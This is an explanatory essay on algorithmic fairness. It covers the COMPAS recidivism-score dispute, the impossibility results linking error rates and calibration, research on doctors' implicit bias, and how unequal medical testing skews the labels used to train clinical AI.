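The factory explanation would pass the same kind of check, since the gap would disappear among people living equally close to a factory. The statistics therefore aren't enough to distinguish injustice from other causes. Doing so requires evidence about how the groups came to live where they do, such as housing laws, old maps or a comparison with towns that were never segregated. Weerts (2021) makes the general point in *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* that it is impossible to tell from data alone which features cause which.

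Comparing people in similar situations can also reverse a gap. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, accepted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. But women tended to apply to programmes that rejected most applicants, and comparing men and women within programmes reversed the gap.

The choice of comparison must be justified, though. Weerts imagines a society where women earn less than men partly because they work fewer hours, and suggests comparing people with similar hours. That comparison is reasonable if the women chose to work fewer hours. If employers kept them out of full-time jobs, it would leave out part of the discrimination it was meant to measure.

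### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over what unequal outcomes prove is about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to help decide whom to release before trial. It scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, based on a questionnaire about past arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race.

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists at ProPublica, a US news organisation, obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels "medium" or "high", as a flag. Their results are below, with one further measure, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

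| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those with a new arrest (true positive rate) | 1,369 (72%) | 505 (52%) |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| New arrest, among those flagged (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a flag meant much the same for both groups, as the PPVs in the last row suggest.

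In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel defended the scores on similar grounds. They checked calibration, which requires people with the same score to be arrested again equally often, whatever their group. In the low-risk category, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium risk, and 73% and 75% for high risk.

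They also complained that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, and had tested the program on pretrial defendants although its developers designed the reoffending scale for people on probation. The cut-off does not explain the gap, because Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged when ProPublica counted only high scores. The complaint about pretrial defendants is a criticism of Broward County, which used the scale on them.

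*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined whether longer criminal records accounted for the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. The adjustment assumed a straight-line effect of age, so it may not have removed all of age's influence on the scores.

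In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in the data that earlier analyses had used. Defendants scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up, so they should all have been left out, but ProPublica dropped only those with no new arrest and kept 998 who had one. Removing these 998 lowers the base rate from 45% to 36% overall, to 43% for Black defendants and to 30% for white defendants. The PPVs fall to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants.

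Correcting ProPublica's mistake does not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, so its main finding still holds. The correction slightly weakens the company's defence, since the difference in PPV grows from four percentage points to six. Most of the argument concerned Black and white defendants, but *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) also reported a disparate impact on Hispanic defendants.

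### Why both sides had correct figures

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are linked by arithmetic. Take N people, of whom a share p have the outcome, so p is the base rate. The program correctly flags N × p × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. Since these make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, the number of people it flags wrongly is

N × p × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

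FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, they must have different false positive rates. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.6, and each group has 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
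| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

The program works equally well for both groups by two measures, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate.

Most of the gap in false positive rates in ProPublica's original figures comes from the groups' different base rates of reoffending. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, white defendants' lower base rate would still have given them a false positive rate of about 27%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Chouldechova calculated that to close the gap while keeping PPV equal, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black defendants who reoffend, instead of 28%. She preferred, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ between groups, for example by using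 separate cut-offs.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that have no cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Within each group, a score of, say, 0.7 means that 70% of the people with that score have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have it get the same average score in both groups.

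No method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibrated scores average out to the base rate, so in each group

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 + x − y) = x

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both values of p only if x = 0 and y = 1. The method must then give everyone with the outcome a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, so it must predict perfectly.

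Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to judges and doctors as well as software, because it doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

### Which measure should count?

The case for equal false positive rates is strongest when a flag leads to punishment. Suppose a court jailed every flagged defendant for 12 months and released everyone else. With the COMPAS figures, Black defendants who would have had no new arrest would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than their white counterparts (12 × 0.214), even though the flags were about equally reliable for both groups.

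Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that error rates are a poor test of discrimination. In their view, a judge should estimate each defendant's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the cut-off is 50%. Two people who are equally risky then get the same decision, whatever their group.

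Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how many people in each group are close to the cut-off and how many are far from it. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. To equalise the rates, a judge would have to detain some lower-risk people in one group or release some higher-risk people in the other. Those releases could harm the group the judge meant to help, since most victims of violent crime know their attacker.

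"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" argues that calibrated scores can still be discriminatory. A bank could score people by neighbourhood alone and ignore their incomes and credit histories. Its scores would be calibrated if two racial groups defaulted equally often within each neighbourhood, but it would refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas. Leaving out a relevant trait, such as gender, can also make scores misleading. In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. A judge who treated these women and men alike would be too harsh on the women.

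In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examined 11 proposed measures of fairness and argued that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration. His argument uses a deliberately artificial case. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

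| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, by chance of heads | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The program does not use a person's room to make its predictions, and no other method could predict better. It therefore seems fair to everyone, even though it fails every fairness measure except calibration. Its error rates differ because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict, so unequal error rates can arise without unfairness even when base rates are equal, as they are here.

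Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room number, has a history of oppression behind it and affects the features that programs use. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have more similar spreads of risk than these two rooms. Even if the argument is right, a gap in error rates could still be some evidence of unfairness, and decisions based on a fair prediction could still be unjust. In such cases, Hedden may prefer to change the decision, or the conditions that produced the difference, instead of the prediction.

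*People are not coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Unlike a coin's label, which describes that coin, a defendant's risk score describes what happened to other people with similar records, and the defendant may reasonably object to bearing the consequences of those people's behaviour. This argument limits how far the coin case applies to courts, but it doesn't by itself establish that error rates must be equal.

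The argument for a single cut-off also has weak points, because it assumes that the scores match people's real risk and that a mistake harms everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify a different cut-off for them. More accurate scores would ease part of the problem. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data and a fixed cut-off, decisions that are more accurate about the real outcome come closer to treating equally risky people alike, within a margin.

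### When the outcome itself is in doubt

Hedden assumes that his coins have correct labels. But ProPublica, Northpointe and their critics all judged COMPAS by new arrests, which miss a great deal of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

If police catch offenders in one group more often, every measure in the dispute can be misleading. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom reoffend. A program flags 300 of the reoffenders and 100 of the others in each group, so it treats the groups identically. Police then arrest 75% of the reoffenders in group A but 50% in group B, whether or not the program flagged them.

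| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual false positive rate | 100/600 = 17% | 100/600 = 17% |
| Actual PPV | 300/400 = 75% | 300/400 = 75% |
| Base rate, judged by arrests | 300/1,000 = 30% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | 175/700 = 25% | 250/800 = 31% |
| PPV, judged by arrests | 225/400 = 56% | 150/400 = 38% |

An auditor with only the arrest records would conclude that the program is too harsh on group B, because more of group B's offenders go uncaught and look like false alarms. If the program were adjusted to flag fewer people in group B or more in group A, it would look fair in the records but be unfair to group A, which is policed more heavily. The calibration check that Flores and colleagues ran on COMPAS could not detect such an error.

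In Barenstein's corrected data, the base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. For unequal policing to explain the whole difference, a Black reoffender would have to be about 1.4 times as likely to be caught as a white one, assuming that both groups reoffended equally often and that police arrested only real offenders. That is plausible for drug offences, given the Oakland estimates of similar drug use but very different arrest rates. It is harder to assume for all crimes together, and these data can't show whether it is true.

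Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend predicting arrests for violent crime, because researchers believe that police record violence more evenly than minor offences. But ProPublica found a similar gap in COMPAS's separate score for violence, where Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. Unequal recording of minor offences is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in error rates. A better label also corrects only the outcome being predicted. COMPAS uses past arrests as an input, so uneven policing can still raise a defendant's score even if the program predicts only violence.

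## How far does the comparison with doctors' implicit bias hold?

COMPAS and Impact Pro assist with judgements that people used to make alone, and people can also disadvantage a group without intending to. Psychologists attribute part of this to implicit bias, the automatic associations that people have with social groups. Doctors are a useful comparison because their profession commits them to treating patients equally, and researchers have tested thousands of them for implicit bias. Like a model, a doctor may pick up a pattern from society that nobody explicitly taught.

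### Reaction times and invented patients

The usual measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which times people as they sort words and pictures. In the race version, a person uses two keys to sort faces as Black or white and words as pleasant or unpleasant. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and Black faces share one with unpleasant words. Another round swaps the pairings. Someone who is faster in the first of these rounds gets a pro-white score, on the assumption that people respond faster when they already associate the things that share a key.

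The score is the difference between the average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of the person's times. If someone averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 820 in the second, with a standard deviation of 240, the score is 120/240 = 0.5. Scores run from −2 to 2. A score above 0.35 counts as a moderate pro-white bias, and one above 0.65 as a strong bias.

The IAT measures associations, not how anyone treats a patient. Vela, Erondu and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, add that a person's score can vary considerably between sittings, and that the test is unsuitable for labelling individuals as racist or sexist.

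The other common method uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. Researchers write one case, change a single detail, such as the patient's race, and give the versions to different doctors. They then compare the average diagnosis or treatment for each version. A difference too large to be chance shows that the detail affected the doctors' answers, which the IAT cannot show.

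But a vignette study can't show whether the effect was unconscious, because a doctor who discriminated on purpose would give the same answers. FitzGerald and Hurst (2017), in *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals*, call the use of vignettes the "assumption method" because researchers have to assume that most doctors consciously want to disregard race. The method also can't identify which doctors are biased if each reads only one version. Showing every version to every doctor would solve that problem but could reveal the study's purpose.

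Some differences could also reflect medical reasoning. Doctors in several vignette studies were less certain of a heart disease diagnosis for a woman than for a man with the same symptoms, and they might have been relying on how common the disease is in each sex. In one study that FitzGerald and Hurst reviewed, however, 256 US doctors' own estimates of how common the disease was did not account for the difference.

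### Why reviews reach different conclusions

FitzGerald and Hurst searched for studies published between March 2003 and March 2013 and found 42 that met their criteria. Of these, 25 used vignettes and 17 used the Implicit Association Test or another reaction-time measure. They found evidence of bias in 35 of the 42, and doctors and nurses seemed to be about as biased as everyone else. Which patients were at a disadvantage varied by country. In German-speaking Switzerland, doctors treated a fictional Serbian patient less favourably but showed no significant bias against one from Ghana.

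The count of 35 overstates the independent evidence, because eight of the papers appear to analyse overlapping data from the same experiment. Also, 27 of the 42 did not report calculating how many participants they needed, and only three studies took place in real consultations. Vignettes do not isolate implicit attitudes, so the 35 studies cannot all be counted as proof of unconscious bias.

FitzGerald and Hurst wrote that every study that looked for a link between implicit bias and the quality of care had found one. Dehon, Weiss and colleagues (2017), in *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Physician Implicit Racial Bias*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They looked only at studies that compared doctors' IAT scores with their clinical decisions, and found nine, with 1,910 participants in total. Doctors commonly had pro-white scores, but only two of the studies found a link between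 scores and decisions, and both provided low-quality evidence.

The two reviews disagree partly because FitzGerald and Hurst included studies of how patients rated their conversations with doctors, while Dehon and colleagues counted only decisions and included three more years of research. A third review, *A decade of studying implicit racial/ethnic bias in healthcare providers*, separated the two kinds of outcome. Six studies linked higher bias to differences in treatment recommendations or other aspects of care, and eight found no significant link. But all seven studies of real conversations found that more biased clinicians communicated less well.

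More recent evidence shows a similar pattern. Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues (2023), in *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, reviewed 81 studies, 70 of which found some bias. Of the 20 that used both an IAT and vignettes, seven found bias on the IAT but no difference in decisions. One team studied about 210 US clinicians and the medical records of their patients with high blood pressure. Black patients gave lower ratings to clinicians with stronger bias, but the records showed no difference in treatment.

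### Simulated consultations

Poor communication can do harm even if the prescription is correct, since patients who don't trust a doctor may delay care or ignore advice. Gonzalez, Ark and colleagues (2024) studied how 60 early-career doctors in New York communicated with patients in *Racial Implicit Bias and Communication Among Physicians in a Simulated Environment*. Each doctor had a 15-minute video consultation with an actor playing a 52-year-old man whose stomach pain was a sign of heart trouble. The actors, three Black and six white, didn't know what the study was about.

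The researchers made the consultation stressful on purpose. It followed an emotionally demanding practice case, the symptoms were ambiguous, and a nurse interrupted to say that the next patient was in a lot of pain. Afterwards, the actors rated each doctor's communication from 1 to 5, and the doctors took the IAT at the end of the session.

White actors rated doctors 1.31 points higher for each one-point increase in pro-white score on the IAT. For Black actors, the estimated increase was 1.29 points smaller, so their ratings barely changed with the doctor's score (1.31 − 1.29 = 0.02). Pro-white doctors therefore seem to have communicated better with white patients, rather than worse with Black ones. According to the paper's summary, Black actors rated the doctors more negatively, but that is true only relative to the trend among white actors. At an IAT score of 0.4, about the study's average,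 the model predicts ratings roughly 0.6 points higher from Black actors than from white actors.

The study used only three Black actors, so one generous or strict marker could have shifted the results. It also didn't include a calm version of the consultation, so it can't show that stress brought out the bias.

### Vascular specialists and their patients

Hardly any studies have linked doctors' IAT scores to the treatment they gave real patients. *Implicit Racial Bias and Unintentional Harm in Vascular Care* (Kalbaugh, Beidelman and colleagues, 2025) links them for claudication, a circulation problem in the legs that limits how far people can walk. Most people with claudication can manage without surgery. Guidelines do not support treating it with procedures on the arteries below the knee, because these procedures raise the risk of losing the leg.

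The team invited 2,512 US vascular specialists to take the race IAT and could analyse 218, or 9%. Of these, 72% had a pro-white score, 17% showed no preference and 11% had a pro-Black score. Between 2012 and 2022, these 218 specialists performed procedures on 6,588 patients with claudication, of whom 1,189 were Black. Below-knee procedures made up 19% of procedures for Black patients and 13% for white patients.

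The researchers then asked whether this gap was larger for doctors with pro-white scores. They compared odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), adjusting for the patient's age, sex, smoking, diabetes, severity of disease and other factors. The last row of the table is an invented example.

| | Doctors with no measured bias | Doctors with pro-white scores |
|---|---|---|
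| Black patients' odds of a below-knee procedure, compared with white patients' | 1.24 | 1.24 × 1.62 = 2.01 |
| Share of Black patients who have one, if 10% of white patients do | 12% | 18% |

The interaction odds ratio of 1.62 measures how much wider the gap is for doctors with pro-white scores. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 2.57, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one. Without the adjustments, the ratio was 1.42 and the interval (0.91 to 2.19) included 1, which would mean no difference. The result is suggestive, but a slightly different set of adjustments might have made it disappear.

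The low response rate adds to the doubt. The team weighted the data to make the sample resemble all the specialists in the registry, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how interested the doctors were in racial bias. The doctors also took the test in 2021 and 2022, up to ten years after the operations.

Kalbaugh and colleagues give a correlation of 0.50 between a person's scores on two sittings of the IAT. If scores follow a bell curve, a doctor who scores in the more biased half has only a two in three chance of doing so again. Such random errors are more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one, so they aren't a reason to dismiss the result.

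The study also looked at amputations within a year. Among patients of doctors with pro-white scores, Black patients had 2.34 times the odds of white patients (interval 1.20 to 4.55). Among patients of doctors with no measured bias, the ratio was 1.29, but amputations were so rare that the interval ran from 0.33 to 4.99. Because that range includes 2.34, the data can't establish that the racial disparity differed between the two groups of doctors.

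In another study, the same researchers found no link between doctors' implicit bias and whether they prescribed the recommended drugs. They suggest that clear guidelines and monitoring leave less room for bias in prescribing than in the choice of operation. This explanation would fit the mixed results on treatment decisions, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the data.

### Does the test predict behaviour?

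Psychologists have argued for more than a decade about how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicts discriminatory behaviour, mostly with evidence from outside medicine. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) report that a 2009 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many studies, found an average correlation of 0.236 between IAT scores and racially discriminatory behaviour, compared with 0.117 for people's own statements about their attitudes. In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) did another meta-analysis, covering race and ethnicity, and found a weaker link.

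The largest analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), covered 217 research reports and 36,071 people. The average correlation was lower again, but it varied widely with study design. Studies with five favourable design features, such as a close match between the bias tested and the behaviour observed, had an average correlation of 0.37, while those with none averaged 0.02.

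Suppose half of all doctors have high scores and half have low ones, and half of all doctors treat a group worse. For each correlation, the table shows the share of high scorers and the share of low scorers who would treat the group worse.

| Source of estimate | Correlation | High scorers who treat the group worse | Low scorers who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 meta-analysis | 0.24 | 62% | 38% |
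| Oswald and colleagues | 0.15 | 57% | 43% |
| Kurdi and colleagues, all studies | 0.10 | 55% | 45% |
| Kurdi and colleagues, best-matched designs | 0.37 | 68% | 32% |

The estimate of 0.37 may be the best guide to what a good study would find, but it comes from only 13 results, and the analysts included two of the IAT's leading developers. The analysts also concluded that most studies in the field had far too few participants. Noise in the test also lowers the measured correlations. If two sittings of the test correlate at 0.5, a true correlation of 0.14 would appear as about 0.10 (0.14 × √0.5).

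Greenwald and colleagues argue that small effects can matter greatly to society because they affect many people, or the same people many times. If doctors' IAT scores had a correlation of 0.10 with worse treatment, 1,000 patients of high scorers would be treated worse 100 more times than 1,000 patients of low scorers. In a reply, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald's team maintained that IAT scores "are not good predictors of ethnic or racial discrimination" under any of the methods used to analyse them. Both sides could be right, because a test that is nearly useless for judging one doctor can still detect a pattern among thousands.

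However, the calculation about 1,000 patients assumes that the association causes the behaviour. One way to test this is to change people's scores and see whether their behaviour changes. Vela and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine methods of reducing implicit bias all worked immediately, but their effects wore off within hours or days. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that making people aware of their bias without teaching them new skills has not been shown to improve behaviour, citing research that includes a 2019 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Patrick Forscher. This weakens the causal claim, but changes that fade so quickly are a poor test of whether a lasting change would affect behaviour.

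### Bias without a stored belief

In *Algorithmic Bias* (2020), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the most detailed argument that human and machine bias are alike. The paper starts with a simple program that predicts whether a person is good with computers. The program stores other people's ages and whether they are good with computers, finds the five closest in age to the new person, and gives the new person the same answer as the majority of them.

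Suppose the five people closest in age to a 70-year-old are 66, 68, 69, 71 and 73, and four of them are bad with computers. The program predicts that the 70-year-old will be bad with them too. Its code only measures distances and counts votes, and contains no statement about old people. If two of those four people had been good with computers, the same code would have made the opposite prediction.

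Johnson then imagines someone who hurries to help Jan, an elderly colleague, join a video call, yet sincerely believes that old people are as good with computers as anyone else. The helper might unconsciously believe otherwise, or might work like the program, by comparing Jan with similar people they have met. Johnson calls this second kind of bias "truly implicit" because it isn't stored anywhere as a belief.

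The argument has three steps:

1. A program can act on a stereotype without storing it.
2. A human mind could do the same.
3. Efforts to remove a stored belief, or any mention of the group, would then miss the bias in both.

The program that copies its nearest neighbours shows that the first step is possible, but not every biased system works that way. The St George's program, which Johnson lists as an example of algorithmic bias, stored an explicit penalty for non-European names. A scoring formula that subtracts points for each year of age would also come close to an explicit stereotype.

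The claim about human minds is less well supported. Johnson argues that it is plausible but doesn't claim that psychologists have confirmed it. Vela and colleagues report experiments in which people who saw admirable members of a group became less biased against it, and people who saw unfavourable examples became more biased. We would expect this if people compare newcomers with those they remember, but also if the examples strengthened or weakened a stored association. The IAT can't separate these explanations, because either process could make someone press a key faster.

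Johnson also points to software trained on web text that reproduced well-known patterns in human IAT results. But if different processes can produce the same bias, as Johnson argues, matching results do not show that people and software arrive at them in the same way.

The third step is well supported for software, since models can still rely on proxies after developers remove race or sex. To show how people might do the same, Johnson imagines a colleague who never thinks about Jan's age but assumes that anyone who trusts Fox News, a channel with an older audience, is bad with computers. One study that FitzGerald and Hurst reviewed offers some evidence from medicine. In it, 321 psychiatrists diagnosed depression equally often in Black and white patients, but judged the Black patients to be of lower social and economic status. The lower they rated a patient's status, the more hostile they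 judged the patient's manner. A psychiatrist who tried to ignore race might still react to this impression of status.

Johnson adds that avoiding proxies can make human decisions less accurate, as it can with software. For example, a philosophy department might hide applicants' names and judge them by their publications. Women make up around 25% of academic staff in philosophy but write only about 14% to 16% of its published papers, so judging by publications would still put them at a disadvantage. Ignoring publications would remove information that most departments consider relevant. Johnson concludes that no purely technical solution exists, partly because past inequality has also shaped the standards by which people judge accuracy.

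The argument gives good reason not to accept a doctor's sincere denial, or code with no visible bias, as proof that there is no bias. It doesn't establish that doctors' bias usually takes this form. Johnson presents the comparison as a starting point and allows that human bias may differ in its emotional side, the content of the thoughts involved and who is to blame.

### Where doctors and models differ

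A doctor's judgement can change during a shift, whereas a fixed model gives the same score to the same record at any hour. Vela and colleagues cite a study in which emergency doctors' implicit bias rose over a shift when the department was crowded. FitzGerald and Hurst describe an experiment in which doctors with implicit bias against Black and Hispanic people gave these patients less serious diagnoses under high time pressure but not under low. That experiment involved only 81 doctors, and just 2% of those invited took part. A fixed model may still have learned from [records that tired doctors wrote](), and tired doctors may act on its scores.

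Doctors also vary more than copies of a model do. Suppose seven of the ten doctors at a hospital would withhold a treatment from a certain patient and three would offer it. A patient who sees one doctor at random has a 30% chance of getting the treatment, and a second opinion raises this to 53%. A model trained on the decisions of all ten would give the treatment a score of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would never recommend the treatment for such a patient, and a second hospital with the same model would give the same answer.

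However, uniformity makes a model easier to correct. Changing the label in Impact Pro removed most of the disparity the manufacturer had found in its data. No bias training for doctors has had a comparable effect.

The evidence on doctors' implicit bias is most consistent for warmth, listening and trust, which have no equivalent in a program that only predicts a patient's costs. The comparison therefore has to rely on treatment decisions, where the evidence about doctors is weaker.

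A doctor who learns of a pattern in their decisions can also reflect on it and try to change it, though Meidert and colleagues note that tiredness and distraction can bring the bias back. Psychologists disagree about how unconscious implicit bias is, and some think people are partly aware of it. A model has no commitment to equal treatment that its results could contradict, and it changes only if somebody changes it. A hospital can ask a doctor to explain a decision and hold the doctor responsible, but when it uses a model, it has to turn to the people who chose the label, built the system or relied on its scores.

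Investigators can experiment on a model far more easily than on a person. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that this could make discrimination easier to prove. Someone accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know the truth. In experiments on bystanders, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present, yet insisted that the others had made no difference. A manager who can't say why one applicant seemed better is unlikely to know what would have happened if that applicant had been of another race.

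Researchers can test for discrimination across many employers at once. In one US experiment, identical CVs received 50% more invitations to interview when they had typically white names. This is strong evidence of discrimination on average, but it doesn't show which employers discriminated or which applicants lost an interview because of it.

An investigator can change one detail of a real case and run the model again. Joe Collier's test at St George's worked this way, and nobody could have done it with a human selector. Kleinberg and colleagues add that investigators can also examine the developers' choices, which are often more informative than the code: what they told the system to predict, which features they supplied and which examples they used.

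All this depends on access to the training data and software. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require companies to keep both for inspection, and warn that without such rules discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Some systems, such as those that place online adverts, update so quickly that nobody may be able to reconstruct the version that made a particular decision.

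Changing one detail can also give false reassurance. If a model doesn't use race as a feature, the investigator can't change it directly and has to decide which other details, such as the address or the medical history, would have been different for a patient of another race. That decision requires knowledge of how people live, which the model can't supply.

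## How do unequal habits of care enter medical AI?

Medical records contain only what somebody tested, measured or wrote down. If staff test one group less often, or a device works less well on dark skin, a model trained on the records can treat that difference in care as a difference in health.

### Who gets tested

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared how often Black and white patients had common laboratory tests in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals, in Boston and Michigan. In Boston, white patients had a complete blood count, a routine test that can reveal anaemia or infection, on 69.6% of visits, and Black patients on 60.5%. But the white patients were typically about nine years older, and nurses rated their cases as slightly more urgent on average, so some of the gap probably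 reflected medical need.

The researchers therefore paired visits by Black and white patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan. The table shows the remaining gaps in percentage points. A plus sign means white patients had the test more often.

| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | +1.7 | +2.0 |
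| Metabolic panel (kidney function, blood sugar and salts) | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| Blood culture (bacteria in the blood) | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Only about one visit in ten included a blood culture, so the gap of 0.9 percentage points means Black patients in Boston had roughly 8% fewer blood cultures than matched white patients.

The researchers could not determine why testing differed, or whether Black patients had too few blood cultures or white patients too many. Hospital admission explains part of the gap, because white patients were more likely to be admitted even after matching. The urgency scores could be biased, but the results were similar when the researchers matched patients without them.

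### How an untested patient becomes a healthy one

Developers of medical models often label untested patients as healthy. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are trained this way. Developers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for everyone else.

Suppose 100,000 Black patients and 100,000 white patients have the same symptoms, and 5% of each group have a bloodstream infection. Doctors can't tell who is infected, so they choose patients at random for blood cultures, testing each group at its rate in the matched Boston visits.

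| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share tested | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Infections found | 515 | 475 |
| Risk according to the labels | 0.515% | 0.475% |

The recorded risk equals the true risk multiplied by the share of patients tested. It is far too low for both groups, and 8% lower for Black patients than for white patients, even though the true risk is the same. A model that can tell the groups apart, directly or through proxies, will learn this false difference. If doctors then use its scores to decide whom to test, they will find even fewer of the infections in Black patients.

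A gap in testing doesn't prove that a model will be biased. Real doctors do better than chance at choosing whom to test, because they test the patients they suspect of being ill. If they tested every infected patient in both groups, and the groups differed only in how many healthy people were tested unnecessarily, the labels would be correct. Chang and colleagues didn't train a model, and they couldn't count missed infections because nobody knows which untested patients were ill. The troponin gap could even have the opposite effect and lead a model to underestimate white patients' risk of heart damage.

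Simulations can show when unequal testing matters, because researchers know which simulated patients are ill. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022), simulated doctors tested patients whose risk exceeded a threshold that could differ between two groups. The researchers labelled most patients below the threshold healthy, trained a model on the resulting data and checked how well it ranked ill patients above healthy ones.

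When the two groups had the same mix of features and the same risks, undertesting one created no gap in performance, since the model could not distinguish them. When one group had more illness, undertesting that group widened the gap, while undertesting the healthier group had little effect. Gaps also grew when the signs of illness differed between the groups but doctors' testing rules did not reflect this. That could happen with heart disease, whose most telling symptoms may differ between women and men.

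These simulations measured only how well the model ranked patients. A model can rank every patient correctly and still score them all too low, so a hospital that treats only patients above a fixed score could miss some who need treatment.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, propose a way to train a model without assuming that untested patients are healthy. The method first trains the model on tested patients and uses it to provisionally estimate each untested patient's probability of illness. It then retrains the model, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. In simulations and in a sepsis task that combined real records with simulated testing decisions, the method reduced the gap between groups without reducing overall accuracy. But it can't learn about a kind of patient whom doctors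 never test.

Not every test shows the expected disparity. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, studied lactate testing in 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis. Doctors measure lactate to judge how severe sepsis is. After adjustment for illness and other factors, Black patients' odds of being tested on the first day were 1.19 times those of white patients (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). Women were as likely as men to have a first test, but had about 6% fewer measurements over their stay.

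This study did not train a model either. Its data came from the same Boston hospital, whose public records, called MIMIC, are among the most widely used for training medical AI. This wide use makes the hospital's habits unusually important to measure, but it also means several seemingly separate studies in this field describe the same hospital.

### What the device reads

A measurement taken for every patient may still be less accurate for some groups. A pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, tends to read too high for people with darker skin.

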